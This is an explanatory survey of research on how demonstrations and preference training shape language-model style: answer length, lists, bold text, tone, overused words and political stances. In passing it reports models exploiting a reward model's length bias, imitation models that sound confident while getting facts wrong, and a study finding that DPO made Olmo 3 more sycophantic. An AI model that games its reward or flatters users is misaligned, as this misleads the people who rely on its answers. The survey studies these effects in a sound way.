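Some features of style need far more examples than others. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, trained LLaMA on ChatGPT's answers and measured how closely its style came to match ChatGPT's. Because ChatGPT's answers vary from one attempt to the next, they also compared pairs of its answers to the same prompt to get a practical ceiling for the match.

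| | Base model | 20M tokens | 80M tokens | 150M tokens | Second ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 67% | 81% | 83% |
| Writes a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 42% | 48% | 55% |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Has an authoritative tone | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% | 98% |

The smallest amount of data was enough for the authoritative tone, but the match on lists kept improving up to 150 million tokens. This is probably because ChatGPT uses an authoritative tone for nearly everything, so the model has one habit to learn. Whether ChatGPT uses a list depends on the question, so the model has to see many questions to learn when to use one. The table can't show the minimum for tone, because the smallest amount tested, 20 million tokens, is already about 27 times the size of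 LIMA's training set.

Two experiments with much smaller sets come closer to that minimum. Marquardt and Brule (2025), in *Fine-tuning on simulated data outperforms prompting for agent tone of voice*, wanted answers that sounded natural when a voice assistant read them aloud. After training on 100 demonstrations, most versions of their model reached the target in more than 90% of answers, and sets larger than 1,000 added little. But the model was already an assistant, so the demonstrations replaced one assistant style with another. The target was also a crude one, a standard reading-ease score.

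Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025), in *From Style to Facts*, taught Gemini 1.5 Pro ten tones, including formal, sarcastic and melancholic, using 500 to 700 short chats per tone. A second model then matched answers to tones with 96.3% accuracy. The paper's examples show why. When told that pineapple belongs on pizza, the informal chatbot begins its reply with "Dude", while the formal one calls the matter "a subject of ongoing culinary discourse".

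Facts were much harder to teach. The researchers trained the same model on 259 Wikipedia articles about events in 2024, and it answered only 11% of questions about them correctly. But they don't believe that style is inherently easier to learn. They estimate that a tone amounts to about five bits of information, whereas the articles contained hundreds of facts, many of them numbers. The tone data, unlike the articles, also had the same chat format as the test. When they varied these conditions in nearly 4,000 further training runs, it made little difference whether the model was learning about its own persona or about the outside world. On this account, a few hundred demonstrations are enough for a tone because there is little to learn and every demonstration repeats it.

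Demonstrations can also set the length of answers. In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) trained the base model Llama-2-7B on all 52,000 Alpaca demonstrations and, separately, on only the 1,000 with the longest answers. The version trained on the 1,000 produced answers about three times as long. With Mistral 7B and Llama-2-13B, the answers were about twice as long. Each comparison used the same base model, so the difference must come from the demonstrations.

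LIMA's demonstrations are, on average, more than twice as long as the 1,000 selected from Alpaca, yet models trained on the two sets wrote answers of similar length, so they didn't simply copy the average length. This may be because LIMA's longest answers all come from wikiHow. A model could learn to write at that length for "how to" questions and more briefly for others.

The same experiments partly supply the comparison that LIMA lacked. GPT-3.5 rewrote the 1,000 long answers to improve their style, structure and level of detail. After training on the rewritten answers, Llama-2-7B beat GPT-4 Turbo in 6.00% of comparisons, up from 3.16% with the original answers, though its answers did not get longer. Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat, which was trained from the same base model using millions of preference comparisons, won 4.96%.

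A model trained on a thousand well-styled demonstrations can therefore be rated at least as highly as one given Meta's full training. But the judge was GPT-4, and it assessed overall quality rather than style alone. GPT-3.5 had itself had preference training, so the demonstrations it rewrote may have passed on a style that came from preference comparisons. The same applies to every model that learns from ChatGPT's answers. These experiments show that a small number of demonstrations can transmit a style, whatever kind of training first produced it.

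### Is anything else learned?

Gudibande and colleagues found that crowd workers rated about 70% of their imitation model's answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. Yet imitating ChatGPT on a broad range of topics lowered the 13-billion-parameter model's score on a test of factual questions from 20 to 15. The model had learned to sound confident without learning the facts, and the raters often missed its mistakes. This supports the view that knowledge comes mainly from pretraining. However, training on 6,000 demonstrations that resembled the test questions raised the score to 27, close to ChatGPT's 31, so suitable demonstrations could also improve factual accuracy.

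Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, measured formatting and reasoning mistakes separately. They trained Llama 3 models to solve school maths problems in a fixed layout, with a chain of smaller questions followed by a marker and the final answer. Formatting mistakes levelled off after about 100 demonstrations, while reasoning mistakes kept falling up to the full set of 7,500. The researchers concluded that the hypothesis is "at best, an over-simplification".

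They also showed that style can mislead a judge. A Llama 3 model trained on LIMA's 1,000 demonstrations solved 14.7% of the maths problems, while one trained on 1,000 maths demonstrations solved 46.5%. Yet GPT-4o preferred the LIMA-trained model's answers to those problems 84.4% of the time and the maths-trained model's 0.24% of the time. GPT-4o did favour the more accurate model on questions that required several steps of factual reasoning, so the effect depends on the task, but it still weakens the evidence from LIMA's original evaluation, which relied heavily on overall preferences.

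Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to measure how much of later training is superficial. They trained only the base model's output layer, which turns the model's internal state into probabilities for the next token, to imitate Llama-2-Chat. They assumed that changing this layer can affect word choice but not the model's understanding. The change closed almost all of the gap between the base model and the assistant in the first ten tokens of an answer, and less of it later.

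The altered model recovered an average of 58% of the assistant's improvement in maths and 78% of its improvement in truthfulness. In one problem about the cost of pastries, it wrote like the assistant, opening with "To find the total cost" and working through the items in order. It then added 204, 160 and 330 and got 894, while the assistant got the correct answer, 694.

The altered model did as well as Llama-2-Chat on tests of safety behaviour, but training Llama 2 on LIMA's demonstrations, which include only 13 refusals, made it more likely to give harmful answers. A small set of demonstrations that teaches an assistant its manner may therefore not teach it to be cautious.

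Part of the disagreement is about what "superficial" means. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, define it by the length of the shortest program that brings a model to a given level of performance. The program can contain training examples, changes to the model's parameters or a prompt, so LIMA and URIAL are both ways of searching for a short program. If a short program is enough for a model to do well on a difficult task, pretraining must have supplied most of what the task requires.

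By this measure, much adaptation is superficial. A program of 4,358 bits, about the size of a short paragraph, raised a 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy on school maths problems to 72.2%. None of the untrained models Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested had scored above 29.6%. They accept Raghavendra and colleagues' finding that accuracy can keep rising with more data, since higher performance may simply need a longer program. They also object to the output-layer test, because changing that layer takes many bits and achieves comparatively little.

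This version of the hypothesis is easier to defend than the original. Under it, a model needs little new information to perform well, but that information may improve its reasoning as well as its format. The results provide little direct evidence about style, because the tasks were maths, translation and following instructions that a computer can check.

Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, make the boundary harder to draw. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *What makes Reasoning Models Different?*, used a variant of Lin and colleagues' method to compare a reasoning model with smaller ordinary models. The mismatched tokens were again mostly stylistic, such as "wait", "perhaps" and "alternatively", but the differences persisted as the answer went on. The share of mismatched tokens fell to about 20% and then rose again to about 30%, with most mismatches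 at the beginnings of sentences. A small reasoning model from the same family matched the large one much more closely, so size alone doesn't explain the gap.

Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning is less superficial than following instructions. A word like "wait" is a mark of style, but it can also make the model recheck its work, so a model that learns to write it may be learning more than style.

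## What do large volumes of preference labels change in a model's style?

A thousand demonstrations can give a base model an assistant's manner, but developers usually then train it on far more comparisons. The added training most clearly makes its answers longer. They also tend to gain lists and bold text, and probably use certain words more often. The evidence is strongest for length and layout, because researchers have trained models on comparisons and measured what changed. For word choice, they have mostly had to infer the effect from finished models.

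### Longer answers

Singhal and colleagues used PPO to train SFT versions of LLaMA-7B on three sets of comparisons. In WebGPT, people judged long answers to open-ended questions. Stack pairs answers from Stack Exchange and treats the one with more upvotes as better. For RLCD, a model wrote a better and a worse reply from prompts that asked for each, so nobody had to label them.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
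|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answer preferred in the data | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Average tokens before PPO | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain left among answers of similar length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the SFT model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the SFT model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

On WebGPT, answers more than doubled in length. Nearly all the gain in reward came from this added length, since answers of similar length scored almost no better than before. The result for Stack is less extreme, perhaps because its answers were already near the length limit.

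WebGPT's raters only mildly favoured longer answers, so most of this effect arose after they had finished rating. The reward model's scores for different answers to the same prompt had an average correlation of 0.72 with length, the highest of the three datasets. Singhal and colleagues tracked the reward model's confidence in each training pair, which stayed close to zero for most pairs. Where the model was confident, it usually scored the longer answer higher, even in pairs where the raters had chosen the shorter one. Length only weakly predicts which answer raters prefer, but it is easy to learn. PPO then exaggerates whatever the reward model has learned, as the reweighting formula predicts.

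The last row of the table comes from an experiment that replaced the learned reward with a simple calculation:

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{length}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

Here $L$ is a target length, set at 156 tokens for WebGPT. An answer of exactly that length scores 1, and the score falls as the answer gets longer or shorter. This reward does not measure quality, yet the model trained on it beat the SFT model almost as often as the model trained on the learned reward did.

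The judges, a simulated panel of OpenAI models, did not simply prefer longer answers. The length-only model's answers averaged 118 tokens, about half the length of those from ordinary PPO. When Singhal and colleagues took the longest of eight answers from the SFT model, averaging 141 tokens, it won only 48% of the time. Training towards a target length must therefore have changed something besides length. They suggest that the penalty for departing from the reference model discouraged padding, so the model became more descriptive to fill the space. Without the penalty, answers grew to 167 tokens and won 53% of the time. The experiment does show that a 58% win rate is poor evidence that a reward model has learned much about quality.

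### Which remedies worked

Singhal and colleagues tried seven ways to limit answer length, four of which changed the reinforcement learning. On WebGPT, tripling the penalty for diverging from the SFT model cut the average answer from 230 tokens to 120, but judges preferred ordinary PPO's answers 55% of the time. Rescaling the rewards worked better: answers averaged 128 tokens and won 49% of comparisons with ordinary PPO's. Leaving overlong answers out of training had a similar effect on WebGPT but made training fail on the other two datasets. Subtracting points for length failed on WebGPT and Stack. In almost every case, answers were still longer than the SFT model's.

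The remaining remedies changed the reward model's training data. The most successful was to discard pairs until longer answers were preferred as often as shorter ones. On Stack, the trained model's answers then averaged 148 tokens, shorter than before PPO, and the judges preferred them to ordinary PPO's 57% of the time. On WebGPT, however, the resulting reward model matched the raters' choices only 52.6% of the time, close to guessing. On RLCD, discarding pairs barely reduced the correlation with length.

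Adding pairs whose worse answer came from a different prompt also helped on some datasets. On WebGPT it roughly halved the correlation with length and shortened answers to 139 tokens with little loss in win rate, but on RLCD it made answers longer and worse.

Developers can reduce the length bias, but no single method worked on all three datasets. Balancing succeeded on Stack, where the reward model could still predict preferences well above chance without relying on length. If a dataset contains little besides length that a reward model can learn, removing the influence of length leaves the model with almost nothing to learn from. These were small models from 2023, and the judges may also have been biased towards length.

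Longer answers may also be a real improvement, since they can be more informative. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French arena that Zilinskas and colleagues analysed, acknowledges that for open-ended prompts, it is hard to separate the influence of answer style from what users actually want.

### Lists, bold text and emoji

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang and colleagues found that people and GPT-4 both favoured longer answers, bold text, lists, exclamation marks and an affirmative tone. GPT-4's preferences were usually stronger. Across about 170,000 of its judgements, the answers it preferred averaged 325 words and those it rejected averaged 239, a wider gap than in the human votes. GPT-4 also favoured emoji and links, but people did not.

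These preferences were weaker in UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 graded each answer separately for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and following instructions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that grading on such specific criteria draws attention away from layout.

Counts like these can't show whether judges prefer bold text itself or just prefer better answers that happen to contain it. To separate the two, Zhang and colleagues took answers with a particular feature and removed only that feature, making 200 pairs for each feature. A judge indifferent to the feature would choose each version half the time. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each judge chose the version with the feature, counting a tie as half.

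| Judge | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5 | 75.8 | 86.8 | 80.5 |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.3 | 88.8 | 97.3 | 77.8 |
| FsfairX | 95.5 | 68.5 | 15.0 | 28.5 |
| OffsetBias | 77.5 | 84.0 | 28.0 | 38.0 |
| ArmoRM | 98.0 | 50.5 | 55.0 | 34.5 |

All five reward models scored bold text higher, but they differed on emoji, so the choice of reward model could decide whether an assistant uses them. Retraining FsfairX to remove several known biases produced OffsetBias, which has a weaker preference for bold text but a stronger one for lists. No people judged these edited pairs, so the evidence about human taste in layout is still only correlational.

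A very small amount of preference data can teach a reward model to favour lists or bold text. Zhang and colleagues removed every answer with a list from an UltraFeedback-based dataset and trained a reward model on the rest. It chose the version with a list 51% of the time. They then added a few pairs in which the two answers differed only in whether they had a list, and the label always favoured the one that did. When these pairs made up 0.14% of the data, the reward model chose lists 71.5% of the time. At 0.7%, it chose them 77.5% of the time, and doubling that amount raised the rate only to 79.5%. For bold text, 0.7% raised the rate from 57.5% to 88%.

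This was close to a worst case, because the added pairs differed only in whether the answer used a list, and nothing else in the data contradicted them. In ordinary preference data, answers with lists sometimes lose, and they differ from the answers they are compared with in many other ways. But the result shows that the total number of labels is a poor guide to their effect on style, since a few hundred consistent labels can determine a feature that tens of thousands of others give no information about.

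### From the reward model to the assistant

Zhang and colleagues next used these reward models to train assistants. A Llama 3 8B assistant wrote five answers to each of 59,000 prompts, a reward model picked the best and worst, and the researchers used DPO to train the assistant on these pairs. The assistant already used bold text and lists often, and it used them even more after training. This happened even with the reward model whose training data contained neither feature, although biased reward models caused larger increases in the features they favoured.

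Repeated training made the effect stronger. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues started with an SFT model that used less formatting and trained it in rounds of 20,000 prompts. In each round, the current model wrote new answers and a biased reward model labelled them. After one round, the model used about as much bold text and as many lists as a model trained on all 60,000 prompts at once, and further rounds took it well beyond that level. PPO also had a larger effect than a single run of DPO. Like the repeated rounds, PPO trains on the model's latest answers, so once the model starts using more lists, the reward model has more lists to favour.

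In *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025) found a similar drift across a wider range of features. They used GPT-4o to infer which features, such as format, conciseness or vividness, had decided each preference. With each round of training, the mix of features in the model's answers moved further from the starting mix. To counter this, they assigned features to each new prompt in the original proportions and described them in the model's instructions. This also reduced the growth in answer length, although they had not designed it to.

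A developer can also correct the reward model directly. Zhang and colleagues trained one to give two scores and to put anything that correlated with bold text or lists into the second. After they discarded the second score, the model's preference for bold text fell from 89% to 50.5% and its preference for lists from 92.5% to 53%. Its accuracy on a standard benchmark stayed about the same. Deleting every pair that contained either feature also removed the bias, but it discarded 57% of the data and made the reward model noticeably less accurate.

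### What preference datasets contain

Studies of length and bold text test features that researchers already suspected. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) instead used the data to find the features. They used an embedding model to turn each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and subtracted one answer's numbers from the other's in each pair. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to break each difference into a few recognisable parts. It learned 32 features for each dataset, about four of which are active in a typical pair.

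GPT-5 described each feature from five pairs in which the feature was strong, and a smaller model checked the description on up to 300 other pairs. A regression then estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of winning, controlling for the difference in length.

Movva and colleagues applied this method to seven datasets:

- LMArena, votes from a public chatbot arena
- Reddit, where upvotes serve as preferences
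- HH-RLHF, Anthropic's comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness
- PRISM, conversations about values and contested topics
- Community Alignment, also about values
- PKU-SafeRLHF, which concentrates on safety
- the mixture that trained the open model Tülu 3

*Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences* found that 5 to 10 features accounted for much of the predictable preference in six datasets. A later version of the work left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding. Its features predicted preferences better than guessing, achieving on average 67% of the improvement that a full reward model did. For open-ended questions, a large volume of labels may therefore reflect only a few strong preferences.

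Movva and colleagues distinguish the preferences a dataset can measure from those its raters express. A dataset can measure a preference about a feature only if its paired answers differ in that feature. Raters express a preference when they consistently choose the answers with more of the feature, or consistently choose those with less.

PRISM and Community Alignment gave raters the same instruction, to start conversations guided by their values, but collected the answers differently. PRISM used 21 models, whose answers varied in style, tone and willingness to answer. Community Alignment asked one model for four answers that reflected diverse values, which produced varied content in a fairly consistent style. PRISM can therefore teach a model much more about tone, which a reader could not tell from the raters' instructions alone.

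The next table shows some of the stylistic preferences that raters expressed, as changes in the chance of winning.

| Dataset | Feature | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| Community Alignment | Paragraphs instead of bullet points | −48 |
| HH-RLHF | Uncertainty or deflection instead of a direct answer | −14 |
| PRISM | Neutral, formal tone | +9 |
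| Reddit | Informal language or slang | +7 |

Raters generally favoured structured layout and direct answers, but most other preferences depended on the dataset. LMArena users strongly favoured an informal tone, while PRISM's raters disliked it more than any other feature in the comparison. Jokes helped an answer on Reddit and hurt it in HH-RLHF. Developers often mix such datasets, and a reward model trained on the mixture may learn a compromise that no group of raters wanted. Raters also disagreed within datasets. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of Community Alignment's raters preferred paragraphs to lists, although its raters on average strongly preferred lists.

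These correlations don't prove that a feature caused raters to choose an answer, or show whether raters were following instructions or their own taste. A reward model will learn from them either way. HH-RLHF's raters may have rejected uncertain answers for being unhelpful, but a model could learn from their choices to avoid hedging even when it is unsure.

### Delve, nuanced and other favourite words

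It is also unclear what caused the best-known stylistic habit of early assistants, the overuse of words such as "delve". In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) searched 26.7 million biomedical abstracts for words that had become much more common between 2020 and 2024 for no obvious reason. ChatGPT-3.5 overused 21 of them. These words were far more frequent in ChatGPT's writing than in news, Wikipedia and scientific abstracts, which makes pretraining an unlikely source.

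Juzek and Ward also tested a popular theory that the words came from varieties of English spoken by raters, such as Nigerian English, and found no evidence that the words were unusually common in any variety. Their experiment with raters was inconclusive, partly because participants seemed to have become wary of "delve".

In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) tried again with Llama 3.2, giving the base model and the assistant the first halves of nearly 10,000 abstracts to complete. The base model used "nuanced" 0.6 times per million words and the assistant used it 51.4 times. "Underscore" rose from 4.3 to 124.9. They think preference training is the most plausible cause, but the assistant was also fine-tuned on demonstrations, which could have contained the same words.

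Juzek and Ward asked people to choose between the abstracts in 30 pairs. The assistant had written both abstracts in each pair from the same keywords and at similar length, but one contained many more of the words it overused. They recruited 400 people from countries where AI companies often hire raters, and excluded 187 of them, mostly for failing attention checks. The rest chose the abstract with more of the overused words 52.4% of the time.

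Such a small preference could still matter. With the penalty OpenAI used for InstructGPT, the reweighting formula would turn it into a roughly 120-fold increase in the odds. But the preference was for abstracts containing many of these words at once, so it doesn't measure the preference for any single word. When the marked version used "nuanced", participants chose it only 46.6% of the time. Juzek and Ward suggest that readers may have found the word suspicious. It is also possible that raters never favoured it and that the model learned it from demonstrations. The experiment shows only that raters could have encouraged some of the overused words.

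### A preference for the familiar

Raters' preference for familiar text may also make a model's writing more conventional overall. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this preference typicality bias and trace it to well-established findings in psychology. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* adds that collecting more labels doesn't remove the effect, because a larger sample only gives a more precise measure of the raters' taste.

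Results from successive training stages complicate this explanation. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) had two families of 7-billion-parameter models write short stories after pretraining, after SFT and after DPO, and measured how predictable each story was to a base model from the other family. Zephyr's stories were 24.9% less surprising per token after SFT than after pretraining alone, and 24.0% less surprising after DPO. For OLMo-2, the reductions were 9.2% and 7.0%. In both families, the increase in predictability came from the demonstrations used in SFT, and DPO slightly reduced it.

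Each family's fully trained model scored the DPO stories as more familiar than the SFT stories, but a model from outside the family did not. Preference training seems to have strengthened each family's own style without making the writing more conventional overall. The study covers only ten story prompts and two small model families, so raters' liking for familiar text could still have a larger effect with other prompts or models.

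Other researchers have reached conflicting conclusions about which stage of training reduces variety. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes one study in which SFT preserved variety and DPO reduced it, and another that traced a cliché of AI fiction, a character called Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in an open model's post-training data. A repeated phrase or plot can evidently come from specific texts in the model's training data, so overuse alone doesn't show that raters liked it.

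### Why developers still collect comparisons

Developers moved their effort from demonstrations to comparisons despite the many side effects, and *Llama 2* gives Meta's reasons for doing so. Many of Meta's researchers initially preferred demonstrations because they give a model more information. But even skilled writers produced answers of very uneven quality, and SFT taught the model the full range, including the worst examples. The writers' ability also limited what the model could learn by imitation.

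People can recognise a good poem without being able to write one, so a model trained on their comparisons can end up writing better than they do. Meta's team also found that people differed less when judging answers than when writing them. Preference training can make the worst answers rare, whereas training on demonstrations copies them as often as they appear in the data.

This argument is persuasive about quality but less decisive about style. Raters agree most when one answer is clearly better, and many stylistic differences are slight. Meta's reward model performed close to chance on pairs that raters considered nearly equal. A developer who wants a consistent style can also edit the demonstrations, as LIMA did. Comparisons are most useful when people can recognise good style more easily than they can write it.

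*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open family of models, argues that training a model to prefer one answer over a worse one can improve it even when imitating the better answer would not help, or would do harm. The benefit comes from the contrast between the two answers. For 125,000 of its pairs, a 32-billion-parameter model wrote the preferred answer and a 0.6-billion-parameter model wrote the rejected one.

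A contrast like this contains every difference between the two models, including ones the developers didn't intend to teach. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 became more than twice as likely to agree sycophantically with users after DPO. Training on these pairs alone produced a higher rate than training only on pairs that GPT had judged. The study measured agreement, which is behaviour rather than style, but a habit of phrasing could spread in the same way.

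### Length and format in current models

Heavy formatting is now mostly a default that users can turn off. In early 2026, Freeburg asked twelve models from five companies to write essays, with and without an instruction to use plain prose (*The Last Fingerprint*, 2026). With the instruction, eleven used no headings, bullet points, bold text or numbered lists, and the twelfth used very few.

Em dashes were harder to suppress. GPT-4.1 used 10.6 per thousand words without the instruction and 9.1 with it, compared with an average of 3.2 in a small sample of human essays. Meta's Llama models used none, although the base version of Llama 3.1 8B used a few, so later training removed them. Freeburg attributes the differences between companies to training on human feedback, but the experiment can't separate its effect from that of SFT. Each model also wrote only ten essays per condition.

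Length still affects preferences. Movva and colleagues controlled for length in their regressions because features resembling it were otherwise among the strongest. Nik Khah and Bahreini found that post-training increased the effect of length on their models' judgments of stories. Neither result shows whether the newest assistants write longer answers than their predecessors, since developers can now correct for length in several ways.

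The most detailed recent evidence comes from *Not X, but When* (Peng, Jing and colleagues, 2026), which studied the Mandarin equivalent of "not X, but Y" in answers from five commercial models, including versions of GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.8. The models used the phrase between 2.5 and 9.2 times as often as people did in a reference collection. Of 307 examples, only four were wrong, but 52.8% were unnecessary, often because they rejected an idea that nobody had raised. One answer about the footballer Lionel Messi stated that winning the World Cup mattered "not because he finally won", although no one had suggested that reason.

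Some reward models favour the phrase "not X, but Y" even when it serves no purpose. Peng and colleagues rewrote answers to use "Y, not X" instead, which keeps the same content. Where the original phrase was unnecessary, three of five reward models scored the original answer higher in 68% to 77% of pairs, excluding ties. One of the others favoured the rewritten version.

The phrase was also more common in preferred answers than in rejected ones in the public datasets for Tülu 3 (by 14.7%) and OLMo 2 (by 26.5%). Both models used it more after DPO than after SFT. However, all five open model families in the study already used it more after SFT than before, so demonstrations contributed too.

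Even so, none of the open models, at any stage of training, used the phrase as often as any commercial model. The public data therefore explains the direction of the change but not how common the phrase has become in commercial models. Commercial developers may have used different demonstrations, stronger preference training or more text written by other models, but Peng and colleagues point out that only controlled retraining could establish the cause.

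## When both are used in turn, which one decides the result?

Researchers can't tell which stage of training produced a habit by testing only the finished assistant. They learn more from checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved before and after each stage. The best-controlled checkpoint studies measured opinions and safety behaviour, and in most of them the demonstrations had more influence than ordinary preference data. The few studies of style suggest a larger role for preference training.

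### Opinions after each stage

For *Value Drifts*, Bhatia and colleagues trained four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They applied SFT to each model, using either Alpaca or WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with a chatbot. They then applied PPO, DPO or SimPO. SimPO is a relative of DPO that has no reference model and pushes the chosen answer ahead of the rejected one by a set margin. Throughout training, they asked the models 550 questions on 11 contested topics, such as whether to stop immigration. GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting, neutral or opposing.

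SFT quickly moved the models' stances towards those in the demonstrations. About 72% of the relevant WildChat conversations were neutral, often because the chatbot had refused to take a side. After SFT on WildChat, the smaller Llama model gave neutral answers about immigration 38 percentage points more often, and it reached roughly that level within the first tenth of training. In Alpaca, 67% of the relevant demonstrations were supportive, and the same model became 15 points more supportive of immigration after training on it. Neither dataset was designed to teach political opinions.

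Preference training followed, using about 61,000 pairs from either UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF. Bhatia and colleagues describe its effect as minimal. The table shows the largest percentage-point change in any of the three stances after training on UltraFeedback.

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 5 | 13 | 11 |
| Immigration | 11 | 12 | 18 |
| Climate action | 20 | 10 | 27 |

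Ordinary preference data moved opinions less than WildChat's demonstrations did, but some of its effects were too large to call "minimal." SimPO made answers about climate action 27 points more supportive. On immigration, it added 18 points of support, slightly more than SFT on Alpaca had.

### Why ordinary comparisons changed opinions less

Bhatia and colleagues attribute the difference to the preference data. They estimated the stance of both answers in each pair and found that the two were usually almost the same. They say the answers differ mainly in verbosity, tone and writing style. Pairs like these can teach a model little about immigration. However, they measured only the similarity in stance. They report no measurements of the differences in style and instead cite earlier audits, including the one by Movva and colleagues.

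To test the explanation, they had another model write a supporting and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. They made two datasets from the same answers, one in which the supporting answer always won and one in which the opposing answer always did. This time, DPO changed the models' opinions a great deal. In the smaller Llama model trained on WildChat, it raised the frequency of the favoured stance by an average of 42 points across the 11 topics when the supporting answers won, and by 49 points when the opposing answers won. On abortion, this model had been neutral at least 85% of the time before DPO. Afterwards, it was supportive at least 84% of the time with the first dataset and opposed at least 90% of the time with the second.

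SFT therefore doesn't fix a model's opinions permanently. They survive ordinary preference training largely because the comparisons contain little that would change them.

The paper's conclusions about the three algorithms are less secure. PPO raised opposition by an average of only 5 points in the same test, which Bhatia and colleagues attribute to the penalty for leaving the reference model. But they trained DPO with a learning rate 20 times higher than for PPO and SimPO, so larger steps may explain part of the gap. PPO also raised opposition by an average of 36 points in the models that had learned from Alpaca, compared with 27 for DPO. The paper prints the same changes in stance for Llama and Qwen in this condition, so one set is probably a copying error, and it is unclear which model the numbers describe.

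The paper also states that a smaller $\beta$, the strength of the penalty, keeps a DPO-trained model closer to the reference model, but the objective implies the opposite. In the reweighting formula, halving $\beta$ squares the multiplier on the reference model's odds. The paper's own PPO results show more drift at smaller values of $\beta$.

Bhatia and colleagues report that their experiments with DPO confirmed their description. A short training run could produce such a result, because the gradient of the DPO loss contains a factor of $\beta$:

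$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \sigma\big(s_\theta(y_l) - s_\theta(y_w)\big)\,\big[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

A small $\beta$ shrinks the gradient, so a run that ends early may not change the model much. Common optimisers such as Adam would remove much of this effect because they rescale gradients. If a run reaches the optimum, a developer who wanted to preserve the style learned from demonstrations would need a larger $\beta$.

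### What a second round of training can undo

SFT normally comes first, so its influence could depend on its position as well as its method. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) separated these two effects in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* They took multiple-choice survey questions on which the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different answers. From these they built 11 training sets, in which the share of answers matching the first group rose from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. They then measured how often a trained model's answers matched each group's.

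The researchers compared five training sequences: SFT alone, and SFT followed by DPO, by GRPO, or by both in either order. GRPO, or group relative policy optimization, is a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to a question and makes the better-scoring ones more likely.

One experiment tested what further training could undo in 11 versions of Llama 3.1 8B whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0% to 99%. In a second round of SFT, the starting point made little difference. Every version became balanced when the new demonstrations were split between 40–60 and 60–40. When DPO used evenly split comparisons, however, each version stayed close to its original preference.

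The formulas for copying and reweighting predict both results. Ideal SFT on evenly split demonstrations produces an even split from any starting point. Evenly split comparisons give the two sides equal scores, so the multiplier is one and the original odds remain. If a model favours one side at odds of 99 to 1, making it neutral requires a multiplier of 99 in the other direction. With $\beta = 0.1$, the comparisons must favour the other side at odds of $99^{0.1}$, or about 1.58 to 1, which is 61% of the pairs. Liu and colleagues found that DPO did need a clear majority of opposing opinions to correct an extreme preference.

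When the training order included GRPO, some versions stayed unbalanced whatever the mixture. This is probably because a model that almost always picks one option rarely samples the other, so training has few chances to reward it. The same problem would keep rhyming couplets rare in the earlier example.

When SFT came last, it replaced the existing preference, but DPO in the same position largely kept it. Coming last is therefore not enough for a training method to decide the result.

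SFT did not copy the data perfectly, however. On questions that the training data covered, all five training orders exaggerated the imbalance between the two groups. The exaggeration remained when Liu and colleagues used the full probabilities instead of the top answer. Using only the top answer would itself exaggerate an imbalance, because a model would choose an option with a 70% probability every time. The exaggeration was strongest after SFT alone and in the orders that ended with DPO.

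SFT can also exaggerate habits of style. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) reports that a model fine-tuned on people's essay feedback included questions in 41.5% of its comments, compared with 27% of the human comments. The model also repeated three-word phrases three to four times as often as people did. An assistant can therefore overuse a phrase that its writers used in moderation, even if no rater ever favoured it.

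In the survey experiments, the first round of training left traces even when a later round had reversed its effect. Liu and colleagues told the models to ignore earlier instructions and give the other side's answer. Among models that ended up on the Democratic side after two rounds, those with a neutral first round switched 39% of the time, those that had been Democratic from the start switched 14%, and those that had started out Republican switched 2%.

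The last group looks very stable by this test, but another test gave the opposite result. When the researchers partly reversed the final stage's changes to the model's parameters, the models that had started out Republican switched 59% of the time, compared with 1% for those that had been Democratic throughout. The later training may have suppressed the first preference without removing it. These experiments all used multiple-choice opinions, so they apply to style only by analogy.

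### Gemini without its later stages

In 2026, Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a similar comparison with much larger models. It took versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been pretrained and gave them SFT on Gemini's own data mixture. It then compared them with the production versions, which had also gone through later training stages such as reinforcement learning.

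The tests covered several kinds of safety behaviour:

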